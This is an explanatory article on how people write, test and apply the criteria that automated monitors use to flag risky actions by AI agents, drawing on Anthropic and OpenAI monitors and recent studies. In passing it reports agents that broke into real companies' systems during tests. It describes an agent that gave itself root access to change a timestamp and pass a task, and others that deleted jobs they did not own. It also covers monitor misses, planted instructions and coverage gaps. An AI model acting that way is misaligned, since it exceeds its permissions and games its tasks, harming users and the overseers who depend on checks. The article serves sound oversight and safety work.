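# Specifying what AI monitors should flag: how people write, revise and answer for the criteria

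## What does an AI monitor do, and why must people tell it what to flag?

An AI monitor is an automated system that reviews another AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags some of them based on its criteria. A criterion is a statement that people write or approve, describing one kind of behaviour the monitor should flag, such as deleting data that nobody asked the system to delete or helping a user plan a cyberattack. A monitor's criteria, with their exceptions and severity levels, make up its monitoring policy. A flag means only that something may meet a criterion, and a person or other software still has to respond to it.

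Companies now rely on monitors largely because of agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. The older safeguard was to have a person approve each risky step, but people do this badly. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's monitor stopped 89%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

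### From a request to a flag

An AI agent writes out some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then issues a tool call, a command for other software to run. It reads the result and issues the next call, until it finishes the task. The full record of this reasoning, the tool calls and their results is the trajectory. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role, a ready-made bundle of permissions, that carried administrative control over the entire account. Claude Code's monitor, which checks each tool call before it runs, flagged the mismatch between the access the user wanted and the access the role would grant, and blocked the call. After a block like this, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

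The strongest response to a flag is to block the action, which requires a monitor fast enough to run before the action does. Many monitors run alongside the agent or after it. The monitor in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* runs in parallel with the agent and can stop a conversation, but an action may already have gone through by then, and stopping does not reverse it. When the monitor stops a ChatGPT conversation, users can often open the findings, compare them with what they wanted, and either let the agent continue or leave the task stopped, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. On a phone, or if the customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data, the chat ends without a detailed explanation. Organisations can also have alerts sent to their own servers.

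Offline monitoring, in which a monitor goes through transcripts of finished work, is slower still. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the routine at AI companies that use agents for their own research. The monitor flags suspicious activity, and a human reviewer examines it, judges whether it is concerning and decides what to do. Responses to a flag range from logging it for later review to paging staff at once. After several of its models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic built a monitor for its test environments that blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

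### Rules, classifiers, language models and probes

The simplest monitors are fixed rules, which match commands or text against patterns somebody has written down, such as a list of commands the agent may never run. Trained classifiers are models that have learned from labelled examples to score each case. A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions. The operator gives it the instructions followed by the transcript and takes the verdict from its reply. Probes are small models that take as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They need very little extra computation because the monitored model produces those numbers anyway.

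Products mix these kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies fixed rules that deny an action or require approval before the classifier runs. Probes also scan web pages and other tool results for planted instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step monitor that Google DeepMind tested to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

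Each kind of monitor receives its criterion differently, but all of them need one, because an action alone seldom shows whether it is acceptable. An agent that uploads code to its team's private repository is doing routine work, but the same command leaks the company's code if the repository is public. Anthropic therefore gave its classifier explicit rules about which kinds of data may go where, and it lets each organisation list the repositories, storage and web domains that it trusts. Without such a list, the classifier tends to block ordinary internal work. The problem is harder in cybersecurity, where Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests closely resemble valuable requests from defenders and, to some extent, everyday programming requests. Somebody has to decide which work is permitted and tell the monitor, because the transcript does not contain that decision.

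The practice grew out of computer security and content moderation. In 1980 James P. Anderson proposed in a technical report that analysts could catch someone using another person's account by searching a computer's activity records for odd hours, unusual volumes of data or unusual patterns of access. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, divides the field into anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, and policy detection, which starts from an advance decision about which behaviour is undesirable. Anomaly detection needs a well-founded picture of normal behaviour, even though it seems to spare people the trouble of writing criteria, and unusual behaviour is often harmless. The monitors described here mostly follow the policy strategy. The long written policy came from content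 moderation. Social media companies needed thousands of moderators to reach the same verdict on the same post, so they wrote rulebooks full of definitions, examples and exceptions. Facebook published its internal moderation guidelines in 2018. A language model with written instructions works from much the same kind of document.

### Criterion, threshold, coverage and response

If an agent copies customer records to a public website and nobody reacts, the failure could have several causes, which look alike from outside but need different fixes. The criterion may have mentioned passwords and keys but not customer records. The criterion may have been fine, but the monitor gave the case a score of 0.7 and flags only scores above 0.8. The agent may have used a channel that nobody had connected to the monitor. Or the monitor may have flagged the copying in a log that no one opened.

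The criterion defines what the monitor should flag. The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a case, so it sets the confidence required for a flag. Coverage is the share of the AI system's activity that the monitor sees. The response is what happens after a flag, and the flag's severity level often determines who responds and how quickly.

Setting a threshold requires a judgement about which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on needless flags on harmless traffic. An operator more worried about missed attacks could keep the same probe and criterion but choose a lower threshold. A monitor that ranks cases well may still lack a usable threshold, as Gao (2026) found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* when testing a probe on an agent that had just read planted malicious instructions. The probe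 scored an attempt in which the agent went on to obey the instructions higher than one in which it did not about 92% of the time. But when Gao fixed a threshold meant to raise false alarms in only 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The sample fell just short of the 40 such cases Gao had required in advance, so the result shows that this failure can happen but is a poor estimate of how common it is.

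A monitor's coverage can fail even when its criteria stay the same. OpenAI's monitor reviews agent requests made through its Responses API but not those made through its Chat Completions API, where other safety checks apply. Within the Responses API, it can automatically stop only conversations whose continuations it can recognise. For the rest, it can send alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chatted with its models to give feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received nothing from some 133 million exchanges. Rewording the criteria could not have helped. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the fraction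 of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

People also need a policy for responding to what a monitor flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a company that acts on every signal will respond to many false alarms, while one that ignores the signals gets no benefit from its detection system. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. Even a good detector creates this dilemma, for arithmetical reasons.

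### Why most flags can be false

Three quantities describe how well a monitor applies its criteria. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that fall on bad cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language-model monitors, uses the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false positive rate, which it calls the false alarm rate. It treats a monitor as effective only if both are low, since a monitor could avoid all misses by flagging everything or all false alarms by flagging nothing.

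Neither rate gives the precision by itself. That also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all cases that are bad:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Take 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
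| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, even though the monitor judges 99% of acceptable trajectories correctly. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find the 90 real cases. If the monitor caught all 100 bad trajectories, precision would rise only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to about 8%.

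Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 activity records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones.

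The problem is worse with agents, because the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. Gao calculates that, if errors are independent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per check has about a 40% chance of flagging a harmless task at least once in ten checks, and a 64% chance in twenty. By the same formula, a monitor that checks each trajectory 50 times needs a false positive rate of about 0.02% per check to reach the 1% per trajectory assumed above.

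Test sets can understate the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms fell on safe trajectories, across four combinations of dataset and monitor. But test sets usually contain far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so the same monitors would probably have much lower precision in daily use. A search that Anthropic ran after its models' break-ins gives a sense of how rare serious cases can be among flagged transcripts. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. Those seven runs amount to fewer than one in a million flagged transcripts.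 Anthropic made the scan broad on purpose and ran it after the fact, when no agent was waiting for an answer, but a live monitor that interrupted work at each of those flags would be unusable.

A second stage of review is the common remedy. If another monitor, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, examined the 10,089 flags in the table, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 81 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to about 45%, but the second monitor would miss nine bad trajectories that the first had caught. GovAI criticises Anthropic's public reporting because the company states how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human.

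The wording of the criterion affects these numbers at least as much as the quality of the model behind the monitor. Suppose that in the 100 bad trajectories an agent destroyed data its user needed, and that the criterion reads "the agent deletes files". If 3% of ordinary trajectories delete temporary files, a monitor that applied this criterion perfectly would flag about 30,000 acceptable trajectories, three times as many as in the table, and a more accurate model would not reduce that number. Axelsson similarly argued that designers of intrusion detection systems must exclude any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, and that they add false alarms each time they broaden a pattern to catch more variants.

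A narrower criterion, such as "the agent deletes data that it did not create, that the user did not ask it to delete and that nobody can restore", might remove most of the needless flags. But the monitor would then need information about who created the data and whether a copy exists, which the command alone rarely contains. Claude Code therefore gives the classifier the current state of the repository before running a command that could discard unsaved changes. The new wording also changes which trajectories count as bad, since one that destroyed data with a backup no longer does. Two monitors with a reported recall of 90% may therefore catch quite different things if their criteria differ.

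## What do the criteria in current monitors say?

Companies publish very different amounts of their monitoring policies. Anyone who installs Claude Code can print the several dozen rules its monitor applies. For other monitors in use in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have released only a sentence or a list of labels. These show which harms worry the companies but often don't make clear whether the monitor should flag a given action.

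### Labels without definitions

OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which covers agents built on its Astra models, checks whether the agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions in high-stakes situations. OpenAI gives three examples: transferring sensitive data, accessing sensitive data and making destructive changes. An agent that wipes a database because the user told it to has made a destructive change but has not misread the instruction, so the monitor should not flag it under this criterion. Vague requests are harder to judge. If a user asks an agent to tidy the customer list, and it merges similar records and loses some phone numbers, whether it misread the request depends on what the user had in mind, which the monitor can only infer from the user's words.

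The documentation does not define "sensitive" or "destructive". OpenAI tells API customers that the error appears when the agent may have misread instructions "in a significant way", but does not define that phrase either. An alert can include a short description of its category, but OpenAI's documentation does not list the categories or report any error rates.

OpenAI has a different list for its own research. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then extended its chain-of-thought monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI says these monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend), data exfiltration (moving data out without authorisation), circumvention of safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour.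 The user's instructions are not on this list, which makes sense for training, because an agent can understand a task perfectly and still cheat on it.

OpenAI defines none of the seven labels, introduces them with "including", and doesn't explain how to handle overlaps between them. One agent in training had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine, and used them to give itself root access and change the time. This could count as reward hacking or as circumvention of safeguards. A lenient reader might call it resourceful, since the task required that time. The choice of label matters when it determines the response. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, but it pages them at any hour for the most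 severe alerts, such as a violation of a "critical security boundary". OpenAI has not published which boundaries it considers critical.

Anthropic has released even less about the criteria it uses to monitor its own employees' use of Claude Code. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a language model, the supervisor, that reviews sessions offline to catch "misaligned actions". The closest the report comes to defining these is a list of eight pathways by which a model could commit sabotage, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor runs on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands, and each time it also reads the earlier steps.

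The supervisor produces about 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common kinds of false positive, a summarising tool condenses the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic subtle attacks, all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 attacks from another group, and all five real trajectories that staff had edited by hand to include an attack. The second model also applies criteria, because somebody decided which kinds of positive it should discard, but Anthropic did not test it.

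Staff then select again, and are more likely to investigate major problems such as reward hacking than rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model.

### Rules and exceptions

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts, has much fuller criteria. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, mentioned mass deletion of files, exfiltration of sensitive data and execution of malicious code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* then described more than twenty block rules in four groups:

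- destroying or exfiltrating data, for example by force-pushing, which overwrites a repository's shared history;
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions;
- crossing trust boundaries, for example by searching stored credentials for one that works;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by cancelling jobs that the agent did not start.

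Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Its examples come from the company's own incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

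The current list in Anthropic's *Permission modes* has more than forty entries, ranging from broad ones, such as "Production deploys and migrations", to ones narrow enough to name a command. For instance, the classifier blocks a recursive forced deletion if the command refers to its target through a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation. It also blocks commenting out a test that checks access control, and deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name.

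Exceptions allow the agent to install software packages that the project already declares and to send a credential to the service it belongs to. The agent may also push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch, although the earlier post listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions to block.

A user's permission can override many of these rules. Anthropic divides block rules into hard denials, which neither permission nor an exception can lift, and soft denials, which either can. Data exfiltration is a hard denial. Permission lifts a soft denial only if the user describes the specific action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier must judge both how dangerous an action is and whether the user's words cover it. It also has to interpret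 phrases such as a host "that doesn't fit the task". Anthropic's post describes the fixed instructions for making these judgements but does not reproduce them in full.

An exception can also let harm through. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected in March 2026 that the allowance for declared packages offers no protection when an attacker has tampered with a package and the project doesn't specify an exact version to install. He pointed to an attack of this kind on the software package LiteLLM that same day. Installing the tampered package fits the exception, so a more accurate classifier would still allow it.

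OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It targets sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. OpenAI publishes the full policy with Codex's source code. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes four risk levels. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical ones never run. Auto-review reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works, so its criteria do not apply to harm that Codex can do inside it.

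### How often auto mode errs

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (n = 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed (n = 1,000) |
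|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most informative because those actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

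In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The figures describe an older system, in which the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and the rules have since changed.

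The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic reports that in the study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands were plainly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about how the classifier handles ambiguous permissions.

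Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model did the grading, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it compared. People who choose manual approval may do different work, which could explain part of the gap. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

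OpenAI's results for Auto-review are similar, though OpenAI gives no sample sizes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real internal traffic. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks through planted instructions in three categories, but this fell to 90.2% when the researchers added other categories, such as destructive deletions. They say Auto-review approved most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of these "misses" reflect disagreement over where the criterion should set the threshold.

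### Criteria for behaviour and criteria for content

Older monitoring policies mostly concern what a model writes. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses twelve hazard categories in its AILuminate safety test: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. A reviewer can often apply these categories by reading a single exchange. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent belong under indiscriminate weapons no matter who asked for them.

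Few of the agent behaviours described above fit these categories. When an agent force-pushes over a colleague's work, the command it writes contains no hazardous content. A privacy category might catch an agent that reveals someone's home address in a reply, but a courier needs that address to deliver a parcel. Judging the transfer requires knowing who owns the data, where it is going and what the user authorised. A company whose agents work with customer records therefore needs behaviour criteria even if it filters for every content hazard.

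### The parts of a complete criterion

A criterion that both a monitor and a human reviewer can apply has eight parts: a name, a definition, the cases it includes, the cases it excludes, examples of both, the evidence required, a severity level and an instruction for doubtful cases.

The name lets people find the rule behind a flag. When auto mode blocks an action, it usually returns the rule's name, such as "Data Exfiltration", and the user can look up the full text. The definition gives the conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply. Inclusions cover variants that a reader might not think of. Auto mode's rule on sensitive details, for example, also applies to commit messages and comments if the repository is public or untrusted. Exclusions keep routine work from triggering flags. The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one respect, like Anthropic's "clean up the repo"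 and "force-push this branch", because they show which detail changes the verdict.

Companies disagree most about what evidence a monitor should receive. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations before the classifier judges an action, so that Claude cannot persuade it to overlook a rule. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse on the overeager actions. Auto-review receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's misalignment monitor receives all three. Monitors with the same definition could therefore judge the same action differently.

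Anthropic's study of flagged sessions grades the severity of harm on a usable scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a reversible change confined to the user's own workspace, 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company.

Instructions for what to do when unsure vary even within one product, and the right default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. Auto mode blocks a deletion if it is unclear what the command would delete, but it does not block a push just because it is unclear whether the repository is public. OpenAI tells users not to resume a stopped task if they are unsure whether it should continue. Its research staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

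### A criterion written out in full

The following criterion is an illustration and does not come from any company's policy. It expands the one-sentence rule that an agent must not send customer data outside the company without the user's permission.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | Unauthorised disclosure of customer data |
| Definition | The agent sends customer data to a recipient outside the company, or puts it where such a recipient can read it, and the user has not given permission for that data to go to that recipient. "Customer data" means any information the company holds about an identifiable customer. "Outside the company" means any person, account or service that is not on the company's list of approved destinations. "The user" means the employee who gave the agent its task. |
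| Included | Emails, uploads, public links, code commits, web forms and web addresses that contain customer data; single records as well as whole tables; data that the agent has compressed, encoded or copied into a log; attempts that fail. |
| Excluded | Sending customers their own data as part of the task; totals that identify nobody; invented test data; copying data between the company's own systems, which a separate criterion covers. |
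| Examples to flag | The user asks why invoices are failing, and the agent posts an error log with 200 customers' addresses on a public code-sharing site. The user says "share the sales totals with our accountants", and the agent emails them the full customer table. |
| Examples not to flag | The agent removes every customer detail from the error log before posting it. The user says "send the March delivery list to Dana at the courier firm", and the agent sends Dana that list. |
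| Evidence required | A tool call that sends or publishes the data, and some indication of what the data is, such as its content or a source that the company has marked as holding customer data. Permission must appear in the user's own messages before the agent acts. The agent's claim that the user agreed does not count, and neither does an instruction in a file or web page. A plan in the chain of thought is not enough without a tool call. |
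| Severity | Critical: the data left the company and anyone can read it, or it includes payment details, health information or passwords, or it concerns more than 100 customers. Stop the agent and page the security team. High: any other case in which customer data left the company. A reviewer examines it within a day. Low: the attempt failed, or the monitor cannot tell whether the data concerns customers. A reviewer examines it within a week. |
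| In doubt | If the destination is unclear, treat it as outside the company. If the permission is unclear, treat it as missing, and ask the user if the action has not yet run. If it is unclear whether the data concerns customers, flag the case as low severity and let the agent continue. |

Several of these choices could reasonably go the other way. The limit of 100 customers is arbitrary, and a hospital might want a limit of one. More importantly, the criterion lets any employee authorise any disclosure, including publication of the entire customer table. Anthropic made the opposite choice for data exfiltration, where a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company that finds the criterion too permissive could add a hard denial for transfers that no single employee may approve, though this would also block some legitimate transfers.

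The evidence requirement also limits which monitors can apply the criterion. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it leaves out tool results, so the classifier's input may show that an agent is uploading a file called export.csv but not the customer records inside. Auto mode lets an organisation describe where its sensitive data is and who may receive it. Without that description or the file's contents, the monitor can only guess from the file's name, however carefully the criterion is worded.

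## How does a written criterion become a decision to flag?

Suppose a user tells an agent to "share the sales totals with our accountants", and the agent emails them the full customer table. This clearly violates the customer-data criterion because the accountants work outside the company, the table identifies customers, and the user offered only totals. An operator can set up a monitor to flag the violation in four ways. They can put the criterion in a language model's prompt, use it to generate examples for training a classifier, give it to a model whose developer trained it to apply any policy, or translate it into formal rules. The choice affects what it takes to change the criterion later, whether anyone can explain a flag, and which errors reviewers should expect.

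### Putting the policy in a prompt

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both roughly follow this route. A language model reads the policy and the transcript and returns a verdict. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a judge and prints a typical prompt for one. The prompt requires a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", a brief rationale, and the part of the policy that the response violated. For the accountants' email, a good reply would be "unsafe", with the clause on permission and a note that the user authorised only totals.

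Editing the criterion takes almost no work. If the company decides to treat its accountants as an approved destination, it adds them to the list and the new rule applies to the next transcript. Testing the change takes more work. All the criteria share one prompt, so a new sentence about accountants could change how the model applies a neighbouring rule about code uploads, and the operator can find out only by rerunning old cases against the whole policy. An easy edit also may not be an improvement, as with Anthropic's unsuccessful attempts to reword auto mode's instructions.

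In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models apply policies that are new to them. They built 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and paired each with three policies. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training. The model must list every rule that the conversation violates, about six on average. The table gives the share of cases in which the list was exactly right. It includes gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply any policy it receives.

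| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

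Exact match is a strict standard because one wrong rule fails the whole case. GPT-5.5 does better on a more lenient measure. Of all the rules that either the model or the answer key marked as violated, about 10% appeared in only one of the two lists at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Language models also wrote the policies and the answer key. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the key more than 90% of the time but not always, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key. The drop in performance between levels is too large for those mistakes to explain, and it appeared in almost every model.

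When rules are independent, models often make mistakes by matching keywords and overlooking who said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that the chatbot endorsed a claim it had only quoted or denied. A monitor with this weakness might flag an agent for writing "I have not attached the customer table". When a policy has exceptions, models often apply them too readily, because they notice a phrase that resembles an exception's condition but miss the context that rules the exception out. The customer-data criterion lets an agent send customers their own data, so a model might notice that the recipient is a customer and overlook the 300 other names in the file. Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake when it read "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

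Asking about one rule at a time helps in some cases. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 35.3% to 51.5% when rules had exceptions and conditions, but lowered them when rules were independent. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) split the rules of a different benchmark, DynaBench, into yes/no questions. DynaBench has 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each. The F1 score of Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model from Google, fell from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 with the questions. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best.) The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues had already attached the relevant exceptions to each rule, whereas splitting a rule can separate a condition from the action it governs.

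Models also have trouble with rules that depend on the order of events, especially when the events are far apart. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) gave models artificial event logs and asked whether event B had followed event A. Smaller models' accuracy began to fall when about ten steps separated the two events, and eventually came close to chance. Frontier models handled this question well, but their accuracy declined in the same way when the rule became more complicated. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew from one to 20. Distance matters for rules about customer data because a user may give permission early in a session and the agent may send the file hundreds of steps later.

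A prompted model may also refuse to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the SafePyramid cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, but an operator has to decide whether a refusal counts as a flag.

The model's rationale gives reviewers a starting point, but it is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Even the named criterion can be wrong. In tests reported in *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 correctly judged whether content was safe in 84.8% of cases but named the right category in only 75.4%. In roughly one case in ten, it reached the right verdict but named the wrong category. If severity depends on the category, as it would for a leak of customer data, the flag could go to the wrong team or wait a week.

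### Training a classifier on generated examples

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers (2025) to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The method begins with a "constitution", a policy in ordinary language. As Pitis and colleagues describe it, a language model generates synthetic training data from the constitution, and Anthropic then trains one classifier for that constitution.

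For the customer-data criterion, the operator would have a language model write thousands of short trajectories. Some would show the agent emailing the customer table after the user had offered totals. Others would be the same except that the user explicitly names the table or the agent first removes the customers' names. Each example gets its label from the instruction that produced it, such as "write a case in which the agent has no permission". Training adjusts the classifier until violations score high and acceptable cases score low. When the accountants' email arrives, the classifier returns a score, perhaps 0.83, and the threshold determines whether the email is flagged.

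The criterion's wording therefore affects the decision only through the examples. The criterion covers compressed and encoded data, but that clause may have little effect if the generated trajectories contain no compressed files. The operator should check the examples against each clause of the criterion, because such an omission isn't visible in the policy itself.

A classifier can need little compute to run because it doesn't have to reread a policy or write out its reasoning for each case. Pitis and colleagues tested a probe that followed the design of Constitutional Classifiers and their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. The probe needs very little compute to run but must be trained separately for each criterion. It did worse than four-billion-parameter models that the researchers had trained in full on all five benchmarks they compared, which covered safety, instruction following,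 mathematics, factual support and contracts.

Changing the criterion takes more work with a trained classifier than with a prompt. To exempt the accountants, the operator must generate new examples, retrain the classifier, choose the threshold again and repeat the tests. It would be better to keep facts that change often, such as the list of approved destinations, out of the training data and check them with a fixed rule. The classifier could then be trained mainly to detect customer data in files, since the definition of customer data should change less often.

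A score of 0.83 gives reviewers little explanation, because it shows how strongly the classifier responded but not which clause applied. With a separate classifier trained for each criterion, reviewers would know which criterion led to the flag, but they would still have to work out which part of the email triggered it.

A trained classifier's errors typically come from its training data, which may be mislabelled or differ from real cases. Pitis and colleagues ran into both problems while building a training set in which a language model made up criteria for conversations and labelled whether each conversation met them. Three of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers. That model's labels agreed with the human majority on 73.9% of 69 items. When two other models labelled the data and a third settled their disagreements, agreement rose to 88.4%. A classifier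 trained on such labels will still learn some of the remaining errors.

The same researchers trained models on 2,000 synthetic records of telephone calls about insurance benefits and tested them on 50 real calls. Accuracy on held-out synthetic records soon stopped improving, so the researchers had to use real calls to choose between versions. The finished four-billion-parameter models still judged 19% to 26% of the violations in real calls to be compliant, usually with high confidence. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a reviewer would catch few of these. Unlike a Constitutional Classifier, these models read the text of each criterion, but both kinds of model are trained on synthetic data and then applied to real cases.

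### Training a model to apply any policy

In this approach, the developer trains one model on many policies so that it learns to read a policy and apply it. GSPR and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) work this way. The operator supplies the customer-data criterion together with the accountants' email, as with a prompted model, but a specialised and often much smaller model judges the email.

Li and colleagues trained GSPR on 19 taxonomies, or sets of risk categories, that contain 167 policies in total. Each training prompt has an instruction, a selection of policies, the text to judge and the required answer format. The selection varies between prompts, so the model can't do well by memorising a single list. *AdaGuard* (2026), another model of this type, takes a numbered list of rules in which the numbers have no fixed meaning, so "rule 4" may concern customer data in one policy and insults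 in another.

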